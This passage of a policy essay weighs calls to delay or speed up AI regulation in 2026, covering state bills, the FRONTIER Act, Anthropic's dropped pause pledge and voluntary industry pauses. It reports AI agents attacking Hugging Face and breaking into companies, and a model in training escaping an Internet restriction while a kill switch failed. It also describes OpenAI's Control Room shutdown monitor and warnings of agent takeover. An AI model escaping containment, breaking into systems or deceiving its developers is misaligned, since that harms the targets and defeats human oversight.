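The White House could still influence state politicians. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but the Senate did not pass it. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had challenged the 2024 law in court, but no court had ruled yet.

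House members then tried to limit state AI laws through Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their first version in June, and more than 200 state lawmakers objected to that version. On 23 July, two of its supporters introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the act's sponsors, proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one.

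Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports a complaint from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, that conflicting state rules were especially expensive for small companies. His complaint is reasonable, but the option-value argument does not support a ban on state laws. Rinehart wants regulators to keep their authority in reserve, and a ban would take it away from the states. It would also prevent states from trying different rules, which is one way to find out what works.

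### The end of Anthropic's pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. It dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy did not require a pause if the company lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

In its pledge, Anthropic had committed in advance to what it would do if the evidence was bad. Five months before the attack on Hugging Face, the company gave itself more freedom to choose its response after seeing the evidence.

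### What changed after July

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. Google's model had broken into three companies in May, but Google revealed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. If Google knew at the time and had been required to report incidents, governments could have learned of the break-ins two months before the attack on Hugging Face. This is good evidence for the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend.

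The main responses were voluntary.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI pauses frontier training | Ended |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most powerful models again | Ended on 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI is reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Newer GPT-6.2 models released in November |
| 29 September | The White House and six companies sign an accord on internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary |
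| October | Anthropic agrees to an outside assessment by METR | First findings published in November |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | In effect until at least January |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during its August pause. There was still another escape on 20 September, when a model in training got past a restriction on Internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed. When training resumed, OpenAI kept the models disconnected from the Internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

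By November OpenAI had also introduced a system called Control Room. The software that runs a model needs permission from Control Room before the model can answer, and staff or a monitoring program can stop a task within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software blocks all requests from frontier research models. Control Room may do more lasting good than either pause because it stays in place after training resumes, but OpenAI runs the system and could change it.

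The pauses were also partial. OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models for professional use on 17 November, the day before it published an account of its pauses, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller research projects during its own delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

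Anthropic said no incident had caused the delay and promised to extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January, which the company will judge for itself. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the company's 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei recommended, to pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month. Amodei says only a law can make all companies comply.

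On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

California's SB 53 was binding and already in force, but it may not have covered the attack. Its definition of a serious incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a much greater risk of catastrophe.

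The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but they had been drafting it since June, so it was not a response to the attack either. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice, though voters may have been thinking about electricity bills as much as safety. Party leaders had not agreed on how to oversee AI.

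Developers could pause quickly because each controlled its own models and could resume whenever it chose. Legislators had to agree with one another, and four and a half months in an election year is little time to pass a law. The new Congress will be a better test of whether the evidence from 2026 leads to binding rules.

### Testing two calls for delay and one for urgency

Rinehart wants to wait and see "where problems arise". He does not say which problems would be serious enough for a new law, who should look for them and by when, or what law he would then support. The essay therefore fits the definition of disguised inaction, however sincere he is. It would pass more of the test if he proposed, for example, that Congress review a specified set of incident reports after two years.

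Ball does better because he named some of the things he wanted to know, including whether AI companies would come to resemble public utilities or Standard Oil, the American company that once dominated the oil trade. He also changed his mind about regulation when models improved, and supported a particular law. But his condition for larger steps, a better sense of the technology's "shape", is hard to measure, and someone could repeat it every year as the technology changed.

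A claim that time is running out needs evidence too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely being able to write a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This shows that AI is changing quickly, but it doesn't show when a law would come too late.

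His September 2026 essay on slowing the frontier was more precise. It warned that agents might take over computers across the Internet between March and September 2027, which people will be able to check. The July attack shows that agents can cooperate in a serious break-in, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. But neither establishes that agents could take over so many computers by then, and better controls may make the bad behaviour less likely. Amodei also has a commercial interest in rules that his company can meet more easily than its rivals.

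He does name an action, a compulsory wait before companies use new models in AI research. If Congress took nine months to pass such a law, the period he is worried about would already be ending. Lawmakers who believe his deadline would therefore have to start almost immediately. Those who doubt it could still begin by requiring incident reports, which would help them learn whether he is right.
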